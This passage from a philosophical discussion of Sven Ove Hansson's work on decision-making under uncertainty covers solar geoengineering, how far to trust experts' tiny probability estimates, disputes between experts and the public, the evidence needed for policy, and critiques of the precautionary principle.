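In serious cases, the 1994 textbook advises avoiding the options with more uncertainty. This often means leaving ecosystems and other well-functioning systems alone. Hansson denies that this is general conservatism, because it applies only to a special category of issues. But the advice assumes that at least one option avoids the uncertainty. This assumption is reasonable in the earthworm case as long as common earthworms are doing well. If they were dying out, not releasing the new worm would have unknown consequences too.

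Solar geoengineering is a real case of this kind. It would limit global warming by reflecting sunlight, for example with particles in the stratosphere. Hansson thinks it would not be irrational to oppose putting a chemical in the stratosphere solely because it may have unforeseeable consequences. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn write in *The Argumentative Turn in Policy Analysis* that even a thorough investigation of such a proposal leaves doubt about whether all the risks have been identified.

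In *The Implications of Uncertainty and Ignorance for Solar Geoengineering*, Zeckhauser and Wagner (2019) agree that geoengineering has unknowable effects, but say that unchecked warming does too. They are criticizing caution in general rather than Hansson. They argue that harm from acting and harm from failing to act should count equally, and compare the choice to a cancer patient's decision about an experimental transplant. If the transplant adds 4 percentage points to the risk of dying from treatment but raises the chance of long-run survival by 10 points, a patient who wants to live should accept it.

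This is a good objection to any rule that favours inaction, but Hansson's criteria need not favour it. Continued greenhouse gas emissions disturb the atmosphere, affect the whole planet for centuries and push temperatures beyond anything modern societies have experienced. By his criteria, warming is itself a source of serious unknown dangers. When both acting and not acting carry such dangers, the criteria cannot decide between them, and the advice to avoid the more uncertain option is hard to apply. Hansson and Hirsch Hadorn (2017) also write in *Argument-based tools to account for uncertainty in policy analysis and decision support* that decision-makers often have good reason to act before scientists can supply the probabilities.

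Zeckhauser and Wagner also make the bolder claim that greater uncertainty about geoengineering makes it *more* attractive in terms of expectation values, because the uncertainties about geoengineering and warming are strongly correlated and the one about warming probably matters far more. This is harder to accept, because expectation values require probabilities, and they themselves say that some important outcomes of both warming and geoengineering cannot even be identified in advance. The cancer patient, by contrast, had estimates for both choices. The correlation also need not extend to dangers that come only from the particles.

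Their more modest practical proposal is to do research first, then experiments if nothing alarming turns up. Hansson's criteria partly support this order, since a small, short trial is more limited in space and time than full deployment. Such a trial might still miss effects that appear only on a large scale or after many years.

### Old dangers and old novelties

Novelty is a poor guide to slow harms from familiar substances. When chemists warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons could destroy the ozone layer, manufacturers had already used these gases in refrigerators for about four decades. The other criteria would have given better warning, because chlorofluorocarbons spread around the world, persist for decades and reach the stratosphere. The case does not refute Hansson, who says only that unknown dangers come "mainly" from new things, but it does show that novelty should not be a requirement.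 Long use is evidence of safety only if the harm would have appeared by now and somebody has looked for it.

People can also keep treating a technology as new for too long. In July 1974, soon after the first successful experiments in modifying DNA, researchers voluntarily suspended some of this work. Participants at a conference in February 1975 judged the dangers manageable, and the experiments resumed with safeguards. Hansson complained in 2020 that activists and some ethicists still described genetic modification as a new technology with largely unknown effects, despite massive evidence that people can use it safely.

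He sees the same problem in blood donation. In the early 1980s many countries permanently barred men who have sex with men from giving blood, to keep HIV out of transfusions. Better blood tests later made a lifetime ban unnecessary, but many countries still had one when he wrote.

The earthworm example still holds despite this criticism. Genetic modification is an old technique by now, but a worm that replaces the common earthworm everywhere would still be new. It matters which part of a proposal is new, and whether we can learn anything about that part from experience with the others.

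### Plausibility without probabilities

Hansson's tests require that one possibility (B′) be "not less plausible" than another (B). This seems to bring probabilities back into cases where they were supposed to be missing, an objection he anticipates in a footnote. The condition holds if B′ is at least as plausible as B, or if nobody can tell which is more plausible. It is meant to stop people from arguing from mere possibilities when they have better information about how likely the outcomes are.

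The answer partly succeeds. Suppose B has probability *p* and would do harm *h*, while B′ has probability *p′* and would do good *g*. If *p′* ≥ *p* and *g* ≥ *h*, then *p′g* ≥ *ph*, whatever the exact numbers are. So the answer still requires comparing probabilities, but not the numbers that Hansson says are unavailable.

The drawback is that the test is often inconclusive. Implants that restore movement may be far more plausible than implants that control a population, but control of a population could be far worse. To compare them, one would need to know roughly how much more plausible the first is and how much worse the second is, and the test does not require either estimate.

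The second half of the condition, about possibilities that nobody can tell apart, has another weakness. It resembles the principle of insufficient reason, which gives events equal probabilities when there is no reason to think one more likely. The textbook criticises that principle because the result depends on how one divides up the possibilities. A traveller who knows nothing about the weather gives "no rain" a probability of 1/2, but this falls to 1/3 if she divides "rain" into "a little" and "a lot". Hansson's test assigns no numbers, but its result can still depend on how a possibility is worded. "Some medical benefit" is more plausible than "recovery of movement after a stroke", so a debater can strengthen a reply by describing B′ more vaguely.

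In his 2020 article, Hansson relies more on scientific evidence. He discusses the claim that the measles, mumps and rubella vaccine may cause autism. Studies have found no difference in autism between vaccinated and unvaccinated people, and nobody has presented a plausible mechanism. The vaccine could possibly cause autism through an unknown mechanism, but so could skipping ropes and strawberry ice cream, and it is equally possible that the vaccine protects against autism. The argument uses both tests, but the studies make it convincing.

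Hansson had already put the scientific evaluation before the tests in a five-step procedure he proposed in 2011. The first step is to look for possibilities pointing in different directions, the second is to check them against science, and the third is to apply the two tests. The fourth is to judge how serious the remaining arguments are, based on novelty, limits in space and time, and interference with complex systems. Asymmetry is no longer on the list, presumably because the tests cover it. The last step is to look for a course of action that will be defensible in retrospect.

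This still leaves the question of how implausible a danger must be before one may ignore it. Hopster (2021) writes in *Climate Uncertainty, Real Possibilities and the Precautionary Principle* that defenders of precaution need a threshold for when evidence makes a harmful event a "real possibility", and that critics doubt they can formulate one. According to Betz, Hansson has stressed that where one draws the line between possible and impossible can matter as much as the choice of decision rule.

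Philosophers also disagree about what "possible" means here. On the standard view, something is possible unless people recognise that existing knowledge excludes it. Katzav (2025), in *Arguing for and interpreting epistemic possibilities in climate science*, rejects both this view and definitions in terms of upper probabilities. Katzav prefers to count something as possible if it is consistent with knowledge that approximates "the basic way things are".

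Polywater would have been a hard case in 1969 under any definition. Chemists had good theoretical reasons to doubt the warning, but it took further experiments to show that the substance did not exist, and heeding the warning would have stopped those experiments.

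## Experts, the public and the evidence that policy needs

The chemists who doubted the polywater warning were right. But experts also make mistakes, and anyone who relies on them has to allow for that. In the 2005 paper, Hansson imagines that experts have studied a new micro-organism for medical use and put the probability that it will mutate and become virulent at 1 in 100,000,000. He thinks the crucial question for the people deciding whether to use it may be how certain the experts' conclusion is, rather than whether a risk of that size is acceptable.

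### How far to trust a very small number

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, offer a formula for this problem. Let X be the catastrophe and A the statement that the experts' argument is sound. The experts' report gives only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if their argument is sound. The overall probability is:

P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

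In Hansson's case, suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the experts' analysis is flawed, and that if it is, the micro-organism has a 1 in 10,000 chance of becoming virulent. The second term is then 1 in 10 million, ten times the experts' figure. The total is about 11 times their figure, and most of it comes from the possibility that their analysis is flawed.

A flaw rate of 1 in 1,000 is not pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if all journals got as much scrutiny as the leading ones, and many serious flaws never lead to a retraction. An argument can fail because its theory is wrong, its model leaves out something relevant, or somebody miscalculates. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units where another expected metric.

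Correcting an estimate of 1 in 100 million for error will almost always raise it. A flaw might also mean that the danger is smaller than the experts think, but there is hardly any room below such a figure. For a probability such as 10%, the correction would usually make little difference. It matters most for extremely small probabilities. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that a particle physicist spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, a number that no human argument is reliable enough to support.

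The formula does not remove Hansson's problem, because nobody knows the two new numbers either. Ord and colleagues admit this, but think that even crude estimates can change how people view a risk calculation. The result for the micro-organism depends heavily on the guessed chance of virulence if the analysis is flawed. If that chance were 1 in a million, the total would be only about 10% above the experts' figure, but if it were 1 in 100, the total would be about 1,000 times that figure. The decision-maker faces what Hansson calls uncertainty of reliance, with good reason not to take the experts' 1 in 100 million at face value but no better number to use.

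A second analysis can help. If it agrees with the first, and each has an independent 1 in 1,000 chance of being flawed, the total is only about 1% above the experts' figure. But two analyses can fail together, as two safety valves can. If 5% of each team's flaws come from something they share, such as a mistaken theory, the total is about 50% above the experts' figure. The second team should therefore use different theories and data where it can, though this may be hard in a small field.

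### When experts and the public disagree

Whether a person decides under risk or under uncertainty depends partly on whom they trust. Someone certain that current estimates of the effects of low-dose radiation are accurate can treat a decision about it as one under risk, but someone who doubts the estimates faces a decision under uncertainty. Hansson thinks this explains some, though not all, of experts' complaints that the public is irrational, because in these cases the experts focus on the calculated risk while the public is thinking about the uncertainties.

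Hansson regards a wide gap between experts and the public as a failure in society's division of intellectual labour, in which people rely on specialists for much of what they know. But he denies that the fault must lie with those who distrust the experts, since the experts may have failed to deal with the public's concerns. He writes that it "cannot be a criterion of rationality that experts are taken for infallible". *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson 2004) includes an "infallibility fallacy" among ten errors common in public debates.

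Experts and the public may also be answering different questions. Hansson (2000), in *Seven Myths of Risk*, says that experts tend to ask how large a risk is, while the public often asks whether anyone should be taking it. (The printed text is dated 2000, but he probably gave the talk in 2002, because the conference title, "Stockholm thirty years on", refers to the UN environment conference of 1972.) Politicians must also consider things that analysts can hardly quantify, such as social isolation. Hansson wants experts to investigate facts and options and leave the decision to others.

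The public does make mistakes about risk. In a 1978 study by Sarah Lichtenstein and her colleagues, Americans judged accidents to be about as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed more than ten times as many people. *Debunking the Climate Sceptic and the Threat of Self‐Defeat* (2026) discusses "cultural cognition", the thesis that political values often shape lay people's factual beliefs about politically important issues.

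Such findings are a good reason to prefer the experts' figures when good statistics exist, as they do for causes of death. The findings matter less for the micro-organism, for which there are no such statistics. Distrust can also come from experience. Kristin Shrader-Frechette's *Risk and Rationality* describes Michigan residents who put nails on their highways to stop the state from burying cattle contaminated with a toxic chemical. She attributes such protests partly to a perception that government and industry had failed to protect people's health.

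### Doubting experts and defending science

Hansson has also defended scientists against people who doubt them. In 2020 he published a survey of what social scientists had written about climate science. In 2022 he restated its main finding, that many scholars in science and technology studies in the 1990s treated climate scientists' claims as mere social constructions. He also wrote that Mary Douglas and Aaron Wildavsky, the founders of the cultural theory of risk, had expressed denialist positions on climate change.

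Three cultural theorists replied that their theory does not treat scientific claims this way and that Hansson had quoted a 2003 paper misleadingly. In that paper, Douglas and two co-authors wrote that they did not assume one group's predictions to be "inherently more rational or accurate than another's". The theorists said the paper was about how citizens and politicians perceive climate policy. Hansson answered that the paragraphs before the quoted sentence are about whether global warming endangers the world, so the sentence is most naturally read as referring to predictions about warming.

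His reading of the passage is plausible, but it does not show that cultural theory as a whole encourages denial. He says he never claimed that it did. Both sides accept that humans are changing the climate and that cutting emissions is urgent. *Knowledge politics and post-truth in climate denial* defends social constructivism more broadly, as a way to understand why people come to accept "alternative facts".

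Hansson can consistently doubt the micro-organism figure and defend climate science. The figure is one group's calculation about something that has never happened, whereas many groups, using many kinds of observation, have shown that humans are warming the planet. Ord's formula supports the same conclusion. Suppose scientists are 99% sure of a danger, there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that their argument is flawed, and the danger would still have a 50% probability if the argument were flawed. The overall probability is then about 98.95%, so the possibility of error hardly weakens the case for action.

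Vaccines are a harder case because parents who doubt a vaccine's safety are also questioning an expert assurance. Here, though, studies of vaccinated children support the assurance, and refusing the vaccine exposes a child to disease. But most parents must rely on experts to know that these studies are sound. The 2005 paper does not explain how a lay person can tell reasonable from unreasonable distrust.

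Biddle and Leuschner propose a partial test in *Climate skepticism and the manufacture of doubt* (2015), a set of sufficient conditions for dissent to damage science. Leuschner's *Is it appropriate to 'target' inappropriate dissent?* criticises climate sceptics for systematically refusing to tolerate risks to producers, to the public's detriment. This criterion distinguishes an oil company's doubts about warming from a citizen's doubts about the micro-organism. It is less useful against vaccine sceptics, who usually say they are protecting the public.

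### From data to policy

Many disputes between experts and the public are about how much evidence should be enough for action. Hansson approaches this with a model of how scientific information reaches decision-makers. Its central idea is the *scientific corpus*, the statements that a sufficiently detailed textbook could, for the time being, make without reservation. The model has three steps:

1. *From data to corpus.* Scientists critically assess the results of experiments and other observations. Anyone who claims that a new effect exists has to prove it.
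2. *From corpus to policy.* Decision-makers use established knowledge. For many purposes this is the only sensible way to use science.
3. *From data directly to policy.* Decision-makers act on evidence that is too weak for the corpus but strong enough to justify protection.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy uses the example of a substance whose first toxicological tests give scientists reason to suspect a danger but do not prove one. If decision-makers use only the scientific corpus, they will never take this suspicion into account, so the model also lets them use the data directly.

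Scientists set a high standard for the corpus because they mainly want to avoid type I errors, in which they accept an effect that does not exist. Later studies build on the corpus, so a false statement in it can mislead many of them. A conventional significance test therefore limits the chance of a type I error to 5% when there is no effect. It sets no such limit on type II errors, in which scientists miss a real effect.

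In practical decisions, a type II error may be worse. If mechanics suspect a serious defect in an aircraft engine, it is better to delay the flight and find nothing wrong than to take off with an engine that fails. Hansson says it would be a "strange coincidence" if science and policy always required the same amount of evidence.

A simple calculation, which is not part of his model, supports this. Suppose replacing a chemical costs $1 million, and the chemical will do $20 million of harm if it is dangerous. Replacing it has the better expectation value if the probability of danger is above 5%. If the harm would be only $2 million, the threshold is 50%. No textbook would state without reservation that a chemical is dangerous when the probability is only 5% or 50%. In practice the probability may be unknown, but the evidence needed to justify replacing the chemical still depends on what is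 at stake.

Hansson distinguishes two senses in which a statement can be unscientific. It is weakly unscientific if it is not based on science, and strongly unscientific if it contradicts science. Critics call precaution unscientific because it permits action before the proof is complete, but it is unscientific only in the weak sense. So is every other decision rule, including the rule that nobody should act without full proof, because science alone cannot determine how much protection is worth paying for.

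The defence holds only if those who take the direct route use the same kinds of evidence as other scientists and give them the same relative weights, changing only the amount of evidence they require. Hansson's view therefore differs from an argument set out in *Objectivity #2* (2011), which concludes that an ethical interpreter of evidence should maximise the chance of inferring a risk, even when there probably is none. Hansson would let a regulator restrict a suspected chemical without claiming that anyone had shown it to be harmful.

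The separation is not complete, because researchers make risky choices before they reach a conclusion. The encyclopedia entry calls the risks involved in choosing a method, accepting a background assumption or interpreting data "epistemic risk". For example, a pathologist must decide whether to count a doubtful growth in a rat's liver as a tumour, and being consistently lenient or strict will affect the evidence on every route. Stamenkovic (2023), in *Remarks on Hansson's model of value-dependent scientific corpus*, analyses the model's limits but concludes that it is a very good candidate for managing the influence of values.

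### Harm that no study can detect

A decision-maker who is willing to act on weak evidence still needs some evidence, and a real harm may leave none. In the talk on seven myths, Hansson compares three hypothetical substances. A thousand people are exposed to each substance, and each causes cancer in five of them:

| Substance | Disease | Cases without exposure | Cases with exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
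| A | Hepatic angiosarcoma, a rare liver cancer | About 0 | 5 |
| B | Leukaemia | 10 | 15 |
| C | Lung cancer | 100 | 105 |

Doctors can identify the victims of A because almost nobody else gets the disease. Nobody can tell which five of the 15 leukaemia patients are victims of B, but Hansson says the increase is clearly distinguishable from random variation. The increase from C is not clearly distinguishable from random variation, so its effect is undetectable even in the statistics.

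Hansson's claim about B is wrong for a group of 1,000. Even if researchers know the normal rate exactly, the five extra cases are only 1.6 standard deviations above the expected number, and the usual test requires about two. For C, they are only 0.5 above. With 4,000 people exposed to each substance, each would cause 20 extra cases, which is 3.2 standard deviations for B and 1.1 for C. The contrast between B and C is sound, but it needs a larger group than his. In a group of about 14,000, C's effect would be detectable too.

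Studying large groups only partly solves the problem, because exposed and unexposed people also differ in other ways, such as how much they smoke. As a rule of thumb, Hansson says, studies of human populations can reliably detect only increases of about 10% or more in the normal rate of a disease. The lifetime risk of dying from a common disease such as lung cancer or coronary disease is roughly 10%. A substance could therefore kill 1 in 100 of the people exposed to it without any study detecting the effect.

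People usually worry about risks much smaller than those that can be detected. The most common proposals for a limit of concern are 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 1,000,000, and Hansson finds few above 1 in 10,000. Detectable and tolerated risks thus differ by a factor of 100 to 10,000. He warns that this makes it dangerous to infer "no risk" from "no known risk".

His example of the mistake is a 1996 statement in which the Health Physics Society, an organisation of radiation protection specialists, advised against numerical risk estimates below certain doses, where "zero health effects is the most likely outcome". That can be true of each individual and still be misleading. If a dose gives each person a 1 in 1,000 probability of death, survival is by far the most likely outcome for each, but about 1,000 of every million people exposed will die.

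Scientists can bridge the gap by studying how a substance acts in the body and inferring effects too small to observe directly. Regulators can also apply safety factors, as engineers do. In food toxicology, they traditionally set the highest permitted dose at one hundredth of the highest dose that had no observable harmful effect on animals. The factor is needed partly because animal experiments are small. If a dose causes cancer in 1% of animals, an experiment with 50 animals has about a 60% chance of finding no cases.

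Hansson recommends using both science to identify the right dangers and precaution to act on them in time. Safety factors are still rough, since a factor of 100 may be too small for one substance and needlessly strict for another. Knowing how a substance works can help regulators judge whether the factor is appropriate.

### The case against precaution

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* explains the demand for precaution partly by past failures, such as the handling of asbestos. Regulators often disregarded possible harms because nobody had proved a causal connection, and proof often came too late to prevent severe damage. The Rio Declaration, a 1992 UN statement on the environment, adopted a precautionary approach. Under it, governments facing threats of serious or irreversible damage should not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone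 cost-effective measures.

Critics object that the precautionary principle is either trivial or impossible to follow. *Precautions & nature* counts at least twenty incompatible definitions, and no reasonable person could reject the weakest. Strong versions could forbid regulation, inaction and everything in between, because each may cause harm. For example, banning an insecticide may protect farm workers and wildlife but allow malaria to spread.

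Hansson's version of the principle avoids the charge of paralysis because it concerns only how much evidence is needed for action. It considers both evidence that the insecticide is harmful and evidence that a ban would spread malaria. He accepts that the principle cannot settle a conflict between two equally serious dangers, which people must then weigh in some other way. He returned to the use of science in such decisions in *Risk, Science and Policy* (2018), where he argues that it could be improved considerably.

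This makes the principle more modest, but it can still achieve something in combination with other laws. In 2018 the General Court of the European Union relied on it when upholding most of the restrictions on several pesticides, although the scientific evidence against the pesticides was incomplete. Philosophers have also come to take the principle more seriously. Munthe (2020), in *Precautionary Principle*, describes a debate that has moved on quickly from initial "skepticism and scorn".

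Precaution also creates risks, because a lower standard of evidence produces more false alarms. Suppose a regulator tests 1,000 substances, of which 100 are dangerous. Under a strict standard, it catches 50 of the dangerous ones and wrongly restricts 1% of the other 900, or nine. Under a looser standard, it catches 90 but wrongly restricts 20% of the others, or 180. The looser standard therefore leads it to restrict 40 more dangerous substances and 171 more harmless ones. That may be worthwhile if the harmless substances are easy to replace, but not if they include valuable medicines or if their replacements are more dangerous.

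Hansson's model allows for this because it leaves the balance between the two errors to be decided case by case, but it does not determine where the balance should be. The philosopher Stephen John instead treats precaution as a matter of fairness between those who create environmental dangers and those exposed to them. This would explain why the neighbours of Hansson's polluting factory may demand protection before anyone has proved harm. Fairness is less helpful in deciding about the insecticide when the same villagers are exposed to both the chemical and malaria.
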